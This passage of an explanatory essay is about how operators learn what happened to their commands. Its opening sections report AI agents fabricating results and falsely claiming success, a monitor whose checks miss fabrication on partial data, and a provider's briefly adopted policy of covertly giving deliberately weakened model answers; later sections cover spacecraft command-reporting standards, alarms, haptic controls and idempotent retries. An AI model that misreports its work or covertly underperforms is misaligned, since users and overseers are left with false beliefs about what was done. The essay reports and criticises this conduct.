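It mattered which checks were done by code and which by the language model. In an early version, the monitor simply judged whether an answer was fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. A language model can't verify a plausible total any better than the agent can, but code can add up the rows again.

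The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38% to 32%. In 224 of 324 such runs it never acted, because no error had appeared. The code checks had the same weakness as the signallers' screen on the Cambrian line. They compared the answer only with the rows the agent had received, so if half the rows were missing, a total covering half the revenue could still pass. Finding that error would require a separate source, such as a count of the rows in the original table.

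### Whether users check

None of these experiments included human users. Advani writes that nobody notices a false success until the damage builds up, but that study simulated its customers, so this is a prediction about people. The pilots in the eye-tracking studies often didn't check a display directly in front of them. An agent's user often has to open another program to check, or has nothing to check yet. A customer who expects a refund next week can't tell from today's bank statement whether it is coming, much as the VA psychiatrist could learn little from an appointment that hadn't been booked yet.

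Confident claims that are usually true also give users little reason to start checking. If 11% of success claims are false, as in the airline case, a customer who receives three of them has about a 70% chance that all three are true. A customer who then stopped checking would face the same 11% risk on the fourth. An experimenter could measure the problem directly by having an agent falsely report success to human users at a known rate and recording how many open the booking or file to check.

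### When a service answers with a different model

A refusal can also happen before the agent does any work. Some AI services screen requests with classifiers, which are automated systems that look for signs of misuse. If a classifier flags a request, the service may block it, weaken the answer or pass the request to a less capable model. A weakened answer or a change of model can be harder to notice than a refusal, because the user still gets an answer.

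OpenAI adopted this approach for Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, monitors that detect suspicious activity route high-risk requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small part of its traffic and was still refining its user notices. A forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes a plan to tell users in every version of Codex when their requests are rerouted, which implies that some versions did not do so at first. By 30 April 2026, a private blog's guide, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, described a rerouting notice as part of the system. Until such a notice appears, the model name is only a command echo, which shows the model the user selected and not necessarily the one that responded.

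Anthropic went further and hid a restriction when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Flagged requests about cybersecurity or biology openly went to another model. Fable 5 still answered requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, but with deliberately limited effectiveness. Willison points out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that the original system card said these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

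*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The share could have been much higher for the kind of work it targeted. If one request in 1,000 concerned that work, the service would have weakened its answers to 30% of those requests. A researcher who got a poor answer could have concluded that an idea didn't work, when the model had not really tried it. Other researchers in the field could have wondered whether the model had really tried each time an answer disappointed them, even if no classifier had flagged their requests.

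Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling", and the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy on 10 June. Flagged requests of this kind would now go visibly to the model Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes in its changelog for 11 June that an earlier version described the safeguard's initial form.

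According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Claude's apps currently show a notice when the model switches and label the response with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. After a switch, the less capable model stays selected for the rest of the conversation, so a user who has forgotten the notice could judge Fable 5 by another model's answers.

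The reason for a switch may still be hard to guess. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. Text that the user didn't write and may not have seen can therefore trigger a switch, even when the user's question is harmless.

Programs that use these models through an API receive different signals. OpenAI says it may temporarily withdraw an account's access after suspicious activity, and that its API then returns an error with the code "cyber_policy". When Claude declines a request and the developer has not set up a fallback model, Anthropic returns a response with the code 200 and a stop reason that identifies the refusal. The code 200 usually means that a web request worked, but here it means only that the server received the request and replied.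 A program that checks the code and not the stop reason could treat the refusal as an ordinary answer, which is the kind of reply that agents in the experiments most often misreported.

### Hiding a block from attackers

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it had hidden the restriction. The company wrote that "visible safeguards can be probed", meaning that an attacker who sees each refusal can learn where the block begins. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said that an invisible one could be aimed more narrowly and catch very few harmless requests. It warned users to expect more false alarms while it refined the visible version.

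One reply is that a service can disclose a refusal without giving the reason. Users who learn that the chosen model did not answer can discount the result and look for help elsewhere, even if they don't know which phrase or file triggered the classifier. OpenAI and Anthropic now do something close to this. OpenAI tells some users that a request needs additional safety checks, which may take longer, and offers a faster model that may be less capable. Anthropic gives programs a broad category for a refusal, such as "bio" or "frontier_llm". Neither message identifies the detail that triggered the check.

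This answers the case for withholding the reason, but it does not answer all of Anthropic's argument. Someone probing a safeguard can learn from each refusal, even without a reason. A service that discloses every refusal therefore gives attackers some information, and its operator has to justify that by the benefit to everyone else.

Anthropic's own practice suggests that the benefit of visible blocks outweighs the drawbacks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes misuse in biology as potentially catastrophic, yet users can see when a biology request goes to another model. If visible blocks are acceptable there, it is hard to see why requests about building language models needed more secrecy. Secretly weakening answers also seems likely to fool the wrong people. A well-funded team would probably test the code it received and find that it was poor, while a student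 might blame their own idea.

After the reversal, Anthropic told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." A service can meet that standard by explaining in general terms which subjects it restricts, without revealing what triggered a particular refusal. But the notice in Claude's apps doesn't reach people who use agents that other companies build on the API. Those customers learn of a refusal only if the company's software reads the stop reason and tells them.

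## Designs that tell the operator what happened to a command

Like many users of AI agents, spacecraft controllers depend on messages to learn what happened to a command. They cannot see or hear the spacecraft, and a ground station may have contact with it for only part of each orbit. European space agencies and companies have therefore agreed in detail on what a spacecraft should report about each command.

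### Separate reports for each stage

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization's standard ECSS-E-ST-70-41C (ECSS, 2016) splits the handling of a spacecraft command into acceptance, start, progress and completion, with separate reports for success and failure at each stage. Before acceptance, the spacecraft has to route the command to the right on-board program, which can also fail.

| Stage | What the spacecraft checks | Report of success | Report of failure |
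|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | For example, is the command undamaged, and is the destination switched on? | None defined | Always |
| Acceptance | For example, is the service that would execute the command available? | If the sender asked for it | Always |
| Start | Do the conditions for beginning hold? | If the sender asked for it | Always |
| Progress | Do the conditions for each step hold? | If the sender asked for it | At once, or as part of the completion report |
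| Completion | Do the conditions that should hold at the end hold? | If the sender asked for it | Always |

The sender asks for success reports by setting four yes-or-no flags in the command. A report of failed routing or acceptance contains the command's identifier, a failure code and any data needed to explain the code. The identifier combines the sender, the destination and a sequence number, so a controller can tell which of hundreds of commands failed.

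Suppose a controller orders a picture while the service that runs the camera is unavailable. The command reaches the right on-board program, which finds the service unavailable, sends a failed acceptance report with the matching code, and discards the command. Unlike the order to close the bomber's weapons-bay door, a discarded command can't execute hours later, so the controller can conclude that this order will never produce a picture.

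Suppose the controller orders an antenna to unfold in three steps (releasing a latch, swinging out an arm and locking it) and asks for every report. The spacecraft accepts the command, starts it and reports that the latch has opened. The arm then jams halfway, and the spacecraft reports that the second step failed and, at the end, that the whole command failed. The controller now knows that the latch is open and the arm is loose. With only a single failure message, the controller could not have told this apart from an antenna that had never moved, which might need a different remedy.

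ECSS notes that a report of successful completion means only that the spacecraft has checked the final conditions defined for that kind of command, not necessarily that the command succeeded. If the antenna's designers defined no final condition, the spacecraft could report success after sending current to a jammed motor, and that report would be a command echo like the light at Three Mile Island.

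A companion standard, ECSS-E-ST-70-11C, addresses this gap. Its latest revision (ECSS, 2025) requires that controllers can observe the effect of every command in the data the spacecraft sends down. One way to check that a command was carried out is a hardware measurement sent to the ground without intermediate processing, and the Cambrian signallers had no such measurement.

### Matching reports with measurements

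Ground software has to match returning data to the commands that controllers sent. *Advanced Telecommand Verification*, by Armitage and Kalicharan, describes two ways that SCOS2000, a European Space Agency (ESA) control system, can do this. It can wait for a report that names the command, or it can check whether a measurement takes the expected value within a time window.

A report that names the command leaves little doubt about which command it concerns, but it uses radio capacity. It can also become ambiguous when the sequence numbers run out and restart from zero, which happened on one major science mission. A measurement works with any spacecraft but doesn't refer to the command, so even if the antenna's position changes as expected, something other than the command may have moved it.

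Checking both the report and the measurement would be safer, but SCOS2000 allows only one kind of check at each stage. Armitage and Kalicharan write that several missions got round this by checking the measurement at the last progress stage and the report at the completion stage. This suggests that engineers experienced with these systems don't consider either check enough on its own.

The standard's approach to reporting success also has a drawback. The 2025 revision requires that controllers be able to switch off success reports, while the spacecraft must always notify them of failures. With success reports off, silence usually means that the command succeeded. But a spacecraft can't report the failure of a command it never received, and a failure report can get lost on the way down. In both cases the controller sees the same silence as after a success, and can discover the problem only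 by measuring the command's effect.

The reports may soon change. ECSS's *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (2024), a draft revision of the 2016 standard, lists a new approach to verifying commands among its main changes. Bourdoux, Mevi and Peña Hidalgo (2025) still called the update "upcoming" in an October talk with the same title.

### Showing that a command is unavailable

A machine can also show operators that a command is unavailable before they try to give it. Many computer programs do this by greying out a button. The 2025 ECSS standard requires that controllers be able to tell from routine data whether they can send a command that works only in some configurations. Cerner used the same idea when it removed the unlinked clinics from its drop-down list.

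This prevents the false belief because the operator never issues the blocked command. It works best when conditions change slowly, as when a clinic stays unlinked for months. No display would have helped the MD-88's captain, because the autopilot changed mode too soon before the command. A spacecraft's data may be minutes old when it arrives, so the spacecraft may refuse a command that the display shows as available.

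The display can also be wrong. The button wrongly stayed available to the Cambrian signallers, who could reasonably take that as a sign that the system was ready. When a button is greyed out, the operator may not know why. This design is also little help to pilots, who often press a switch without looking at any display.

### What a refusal notice should contain

If the operator can still give a command that the machine will refuse, the machine should report the refusal. The notice should name the refused command, so that the operator doesn't mistake the notice for some other alarm, and give the reason, so that the operator can tell whether to wait, change something or give up. It should also give the machine's present state, which the operator has probably misjudged. For the Warsaw landing, the notice might have read "Reverse refused: left gear not down. Reversers shut."

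The ECSS failure report identifies the command and gives the reason it failed, and controllers get the present state from other data. UN Regulation 171 requires less information from a car, which does not have to give the reason for suppressing a lane change.

No trial described so far has compared operators who get such a notice with operators who don't, so the evidence is indirect. The closest comparison comes from AI agents, which fabricated results less often after an open denial than after a misleading partial reply. But how a language model responds to an error message is weak evidence of how a pilot near the ground would respond to a notice.

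A refusal notice also doesn't tell the operator about commands that were lost rather than refused. Suppose that of the 100 failures among 10,000 commands in the earlier example, the machine refused 50 and lost the other 50. If operators notice 49 of the 50 refusal notices, 51 failures still go unnoticed. Fifty of those are lost commands, which only a design that checks the result can catch. Notices must also be rare enough that operators continue to read them, as the case for silent refusal at Warsaw showed.

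### Alarms when the order and the measurement disagree

A mismatch alarm starts a timer when the operator gives a command. If a sensor doesn't show the ordered state when the time is up, the alarm sounds. This catches the missing change that people tend to overlook. The alarm doesn't depend on why the command failed, so it works for a refusal, a broken wire or a jammed valve. At Three Mile Island, an alarm that compared the closing signal with a position sensor on the relief valve could have sounded within the first minute.

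The weakness of such an alarm is that it must wait out the machine's normal response time, or it will sound after commands that are working. This delay hardly matters for slow processes, but it can decide the outcome for an aircraft near the ground.

Suppose an airliner's crew begins a go-around by pressing a switch that should move the thrust levers forward, but the aircraft's logic has disabled the switch. Without more thrust, the aircraft will hit the runway after 18 seconds. If the engines need 6 seconds to deliver the thrust after a pilot pushes the levers forward by hand, the levers have to move within 12 seconds. A warning at 12 seconds would be too late even for a pilot who reacted instantly. The table compares four signals, counting from the moment the crew presses the switch. All the times are illustrative.

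| Signal | When it appears | Time left for the pilot to push the levers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the switch is disabled | 0.5 seconds | 11.5 seconds |
| Alarm because the levers have not moved by themselves | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Alarm because the thrust has not arrived | 8 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Any warning after 12 seconds | 12 seconds | None |

The thrust alarm appears after 8 seconds to allow for the normal 6 seconds plus a 2-second margin for slow engines. Designers could make it check for the first rise in thrust instead of the full amount. It would then appear a few seconds sooner but probably cause more false alarms.

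In tests by Pizziol and colleagues, pilots took between 3 and 37 seconds to do something useful after their autopilot disconnected. A pilot who needed 3 seconds would respond to the thrust alarm at 11 seconds, with 1 second to spare. A pilot who needed 5 seconds would respond to the alarm too late, but would have had more than 6 seconds to spare with the refusal notice.

Even these figures understate the late alarm's disadvantage. An aircraft climbing with its engines at idle keeps losing speed, and it needs some of the returning thrust to regain that speed. The real deadline would therefore be earlier than 12 seconds. Moving it two seconds earlier would halve the time left after the thrust alarm but cut the time left after the notice by only about a sixth.

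The notice depends on the switch working. If a wire behind the switch had broken, only an alarm based on the levers or the thrust could have warned the crew. An aircraft with both the notice and the alarm would warn the crew early when it refuses a command and later when it loses one.

### Signals an operator can feel

These messages and alarms all compete for the operator's sight and hearing. An operator can feel a vibration on the skin while looking elsewhere, but cockpits make little use of touch.

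Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested three ways of alerting pilots to unexpected changes in the automation's status, using 21 flight instructors in a simulator. One third of the instructors saw the change on a display, another third felt a vibration on the wrist, and the rest got both. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), those with only the display noticed 83% of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. The instructors with the vibration responded to one kind of event in about two seconds instead of five, and to most others about one second faster. *Good vibrations* (Sklar and Sarter, 1999) reports in its abstract that the vibrations did not interfere with visual tasks the pilots were doing at the same time.

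In the go-around example, the thrust alarm leaves four seconds, so saving three more would nearly double the time available. But each group in the experiment had only about seven people, and it tested only changes that the automation made without a command. A refused command may change nothing, so designers would have to make the refusal itself trigger the vibration. Pilots also sometimes missed vibrations while the arm wearing the device was busy, for example moving the controls. A pilot who has just given a command by hand could miss one for the same reason, so the other wrist might be a better place for the device.

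Huang, Aseeri and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation*, used wristbands to send robot operators two kinds of message. A "confirmation" meant that the robot had a stable grip, and an "exception" meant that an object was slipping or about to break. The best version used a squeeze of air pressure for confirmations and vibration for exceptions.

In a task with one robot hand, the wristbands did no better than other kinds of feedback, because the operators could see what they needed. In a task with two, the operator had to watch the right hand pick up a cube while the left held a slippery container. Operators performed better on this task with the wristbands than with no feedback, visual signs or an imitation of real touch. The wristbands gave state feedback, since their signal came from the contact between gripper and object, and it reached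 operators when they had stopped watching the grip. Both tasks ran in a simulation that calculated the contact forces exactly. A real robot has to estimate its grip from imperfect sensors, so it would sometimes confirm a grip it doesn't have.

### Controls that move or push back

In older aircraft, cables connected the pilot's controls to the wings and tail, so the pilot could feel when something else moved them. On an Airbus A320, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to a computer instead. The computer may partly block a command by reducing it if the full command would take the aircraft past its limits, and the stick feels the same whether or not this happens.

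Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues (2021), in *Flying by Feeling*, tested three sticks that let pilots feel these limits.

| Design | Pilots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A tick at the edge of the safe range, a shaking stick at low speed, and forces that stiffen or move the stick | 11 Airbus pilots | No significant change in performance, safety margins or workload |
| Vibrations that indicate which way to correct | 24 private pilots | No significant difference between feedback on and off; possibly faster learning |
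| Forces that resist a harmful movement and push towards a safe one | 12 pilots with the forces, compared with groups that had vibrations or nothing | Safer from the first attempt than with vibrations; worse once the forces were removed |

The pushing stick gives the strongest result, but that result has two weaknesses. On the first attempt, pilots who felt the forces stayed significantly further within the limits than pilots who felt vibrations, but not significantly further than pilots with no feedback. The pilots also depended on the forces, and their flying deteriorated when the researchers removed them. A broken motor in the stick could remove the forces in flight.

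Van Baelen and colleagues' experiment mostly measured whether the stick forces made flying safer, but to improve an operator's model, the forces should make a refusal understandable. The researchers argue that because the forces helped from the first use, they must have given pilots information and so improved their awareness of the situation. This doesn't follow, because a stick that pushes the hand in the right direction can keep an aircraft within its limits even if the pilot doesn't know why it is pushing. The pilots' own ratings of their awareness also did not change significantly.

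Recent work on remotely controlled robots uses a similar idea with a more exact rule, the control barrier function. The designer chooses a quantity h that is positive as long as the machine is safe, such as the distance to a wall. A safety filter then accepts only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a constant. In words, the margin may shrink, but more slowly the smaller it gets. Suppose h is the distance in metres and α is 0.5 per second. Ten metres from the wall, a drone may approach it at up to 5 metres a second, so an order for 3 passes unchanged. Four metres away, the limit is 2, and the filter has to cut the order by 1 metre a second. That difference can drive a motor in the joystick, so the operator feels nothing while the machine obeys and a growing force as it departs from the order.

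Two papers from the summer of 2026 use this force in different ways. In Kim and Byun's *Safety-Critical Bilateral Teleoperation for Omnidirectional Aerial Manipulation Using Force-Sensorless Haptic Feedback* (2026), the filter changes the operator's command to a flying robot that touches and pushes things, partly to keep its motors from reaching their limit. The operator feels the change as a force. In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026), the controller calculates a safe command but does not replace the operator's command with it. The operator feels the difference between the two commands as a force, can push through it, and can teach the system what kind of force they prefer.

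The same push on the hand therefore means on one machine that the robot is not carrying out the command, and on the other that it is carrying out a command the operator should not have given. An operator who moved between the machines could mistake one meaning for the other. The operator also can't tell from the force alone why it was applied. Kim and Byun use it for both physical contact and motors near their limit, which might call for different responses.

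Controls that move by themselves can also mislead, because they may show what was ordered rather than what happened. On a Boeing 777, the automatic thrust system moves the levers as it commands the engines. A pilot who feels them move can tell that the system has ordered more thrust, but not whether an engine has delivered it. When the system does nothing, the levers stay still, which is again the kind of absence people overlook.

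Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, tested whether feeling someone else's commands helps a supervisor. Ten people had to tell which of three moving targets an operator was following. They were right 88% of the time with a hand on a joystick that copied the operator's, 87% with no view of the commands, and 85% when they could only see the joystick move. Only the difference between feeling and seeing was significant, and the operator's own accuracy varied between conditions. Any benefit of a moving control over none was therefore small in this test.

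### Reading an order back

When an air traffic controller clears an aircraft to 5,000 feet, the pilot repeats the number aloud so that the controller can correct a mistake. This readback takes a few seconds and needs no equipment beyond the radio, but it checks only that the pilot received the right order. A pilot can read back 5,000 correctly and then set 6,000, or set 5,000 and accidentally cancel the level-off, as the MD-88's captain did.

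A readback from a machine can show more, depending on where the repeated value comes from. A voice assistant that repeats "heating set to 20 degrees" from its own transcript shows only that it heard correctly. ECSS requires a spacecraft to report the value held in the memory location that a command changed, which confirms that the new value is in place. For the most critical changes, the spacecraft must also wait for a separate command before it uses the new value, so the controller can find an error while it is still harmless. This takes at least one extra exchange of messages, so it suits a spacecraft better than a car about to change lanes.

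### When the confirmation gets lost

Every design that sends a message back is limited by the fact that the message, like the command, can get lost. Computer scientists call the underlying difficulty the Two Generals problem. Two armies camp on opposite hills and can win only if they attack together. Their generals can communicate only by messengers, any of whom the enemy may capture. The generals want a procedure that sometimes leads to an attack but never lets one of them attack alone.

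No such procedure exists. If one did, there would be a successful run in which the fewest messages arrive. The sender of the last message to arrive in that run attacks without knowing whether it got through, so the sender would also attack if the enemy had captured the message. The procedure never lets one general attack alone, so the receiver would have to attack without the message too. That would be a successful run with one fewer message, which contradicts the assumption that the original run had the fewest. The contradiction is avoided only if no messages arrive in the original run, but then one general attacks without ever having heard of the plan.

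An operator's position is easier in one respect, because the operator doesn't need the machine to know that the confirmation arrived. A single confirmation tells the operator that the command worked. But sending more confirmations can't guarantee that one gets through, and until one does, the operator can't tell whether the link lost the command or the confirmation. Suppose the link loses one message in 100 in each direction, and the machine executes and confirms every command it receives. Out of 10,000 commands, 100 never arrive. Another 99 take effect, but their confirmations get lost. An operator who hears nothing should therefore think it about equally likely that the command worked or that it never arrived.

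Sending each confirmation three times would nearly eliminate the second group if the losses were independent. But a dead transmitter or a station on the wrong side of the planet would still stop all three from arriving.

### Repeating an order that worked

Most operators in the earlier cases believed that a failed command had worked. Unreliable confirmations can cause the opposite mistake, in which someone believes that a successful command failed and repeats it.

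This happened on a large scale when Facebook's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 18 May 2012. Trading in new shares starts with an auction that matches waiting orders at one price. Nasdaq's software checked whether anyone had cancelled an order while it was calculating the auction and, if so, started again. Cancellations kept arriving, so it could not finish. Nasdaq removed the check and ran the auction at about 11:30 a.m., but more than 30,000 orders stayed stuck for over two hours, and brokers did not receive confirmations of their trades until 1:50 p.m. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in its 2013 order against Nasdaq, which paid a $10 million penalty.

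The Swiss bank UBS later said that its systems had entered orders several times before the confirmations arrived, and reported a loss of 349 million Swiss francs. A program that treats a missing confirmation as a failed order may work well for years on an exchange that confirms orders in a fraction of a second. That morning, confirmations were late even for orders that had gone through, so each repeat could buy more unwanted shares.

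The safest remedy is to make the command harmless to repeat. Engineers call a command idempotent if giving it twice has the same result as giving it once. "Set the heater to 20 degrees" is idempotent, but "raise the heater by 1 degree" isn't. A command that toggles a device between on and off is particularly dangerous, because repeating it undoes the original. ECSS rules out such commands for spacecraft and requires that repeating a command never cause permanent damage. It also requires a positive reply when the ordered state already exists. Otherwise a controller who repeated a successful command would get a failure report for the second copy and might conclude that both had failed.

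"Buy 100 shares" can't be idempotent by itself, because a customer may want to buy 100 shares twice. The sender can attach a unique label, called an idempotency key, to the order and reuse it for every attempt at that order. The receiver executes the first copy and ignores the others. Even an idempotent command can do damage if it is repeated late. If someone else has turned the heater down to 15 degrees since the first "set to 20", a second one will override that change.

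### Checking the result before trying again

An operator can also check the result before repeating a command. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested this with an AI agent in a simulated office. The agent had to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, or record an invoice. The simulation sometimes carried out a request but returned a timeout, carried out only part of it, or showed an outdated state.

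In one version, the agent retried after an error. In the other, a program around the agent first checked whether the request had already taken effect, retried only if it had not, and used an idempotency key. With the most frequent faults, the share of runs with duplicate actions fell from 72% to 20% in the customer task and from 76% to 20% in the invoice task. Success in the customer task rose from 64% to 100%.

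The experiment had 300 runs, 25 for each combination of task, fault level and version. According to the paper's summary, duplicates fell significantly in all six comparisons, but two of the reductions, both in the customer task, narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance. The improvement may also be larger than most users would get, because the researchers told the first version of the agent not to check the state or use keys. An agent without those instructions might have checked on its own.

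A separate test of the customer task suggests that checking matters more than retrying. The agent succeeded in about 58% of runs when it only retried, about 72% when it checked and then retried, and about 80% when it checked but never retried. Retrying can fix a real failure, but each new attempt also risks a fault or a duplicate.

The check has to cover everything the command was supposed to do. A check that only looks for an invoice record will pass one with the amount missing. The check also has to allow for delay, because a database may show the old state for a while after a change. Mansoor and colleagues therefore let the check return "unknown" as well as "true" or "false", and the program then waits before looking again. Otherwise, the program would have to treat an outdated reading as proof of failure and might send the message again.

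On the morning of the Facebook listing, a broker who had no confirmation from Nasdaq could not have known from that alone whether an order had gone through. The order's correct status was "unknown", and the sensible response was to hold back further orders until the exchange could give a definite answer. But in Mansoor and colleagues' published procedure, the program reports "failure" when it runs out of attempts, even if the last check returned "unknown". A user who trusted that report might place the order again by hand.
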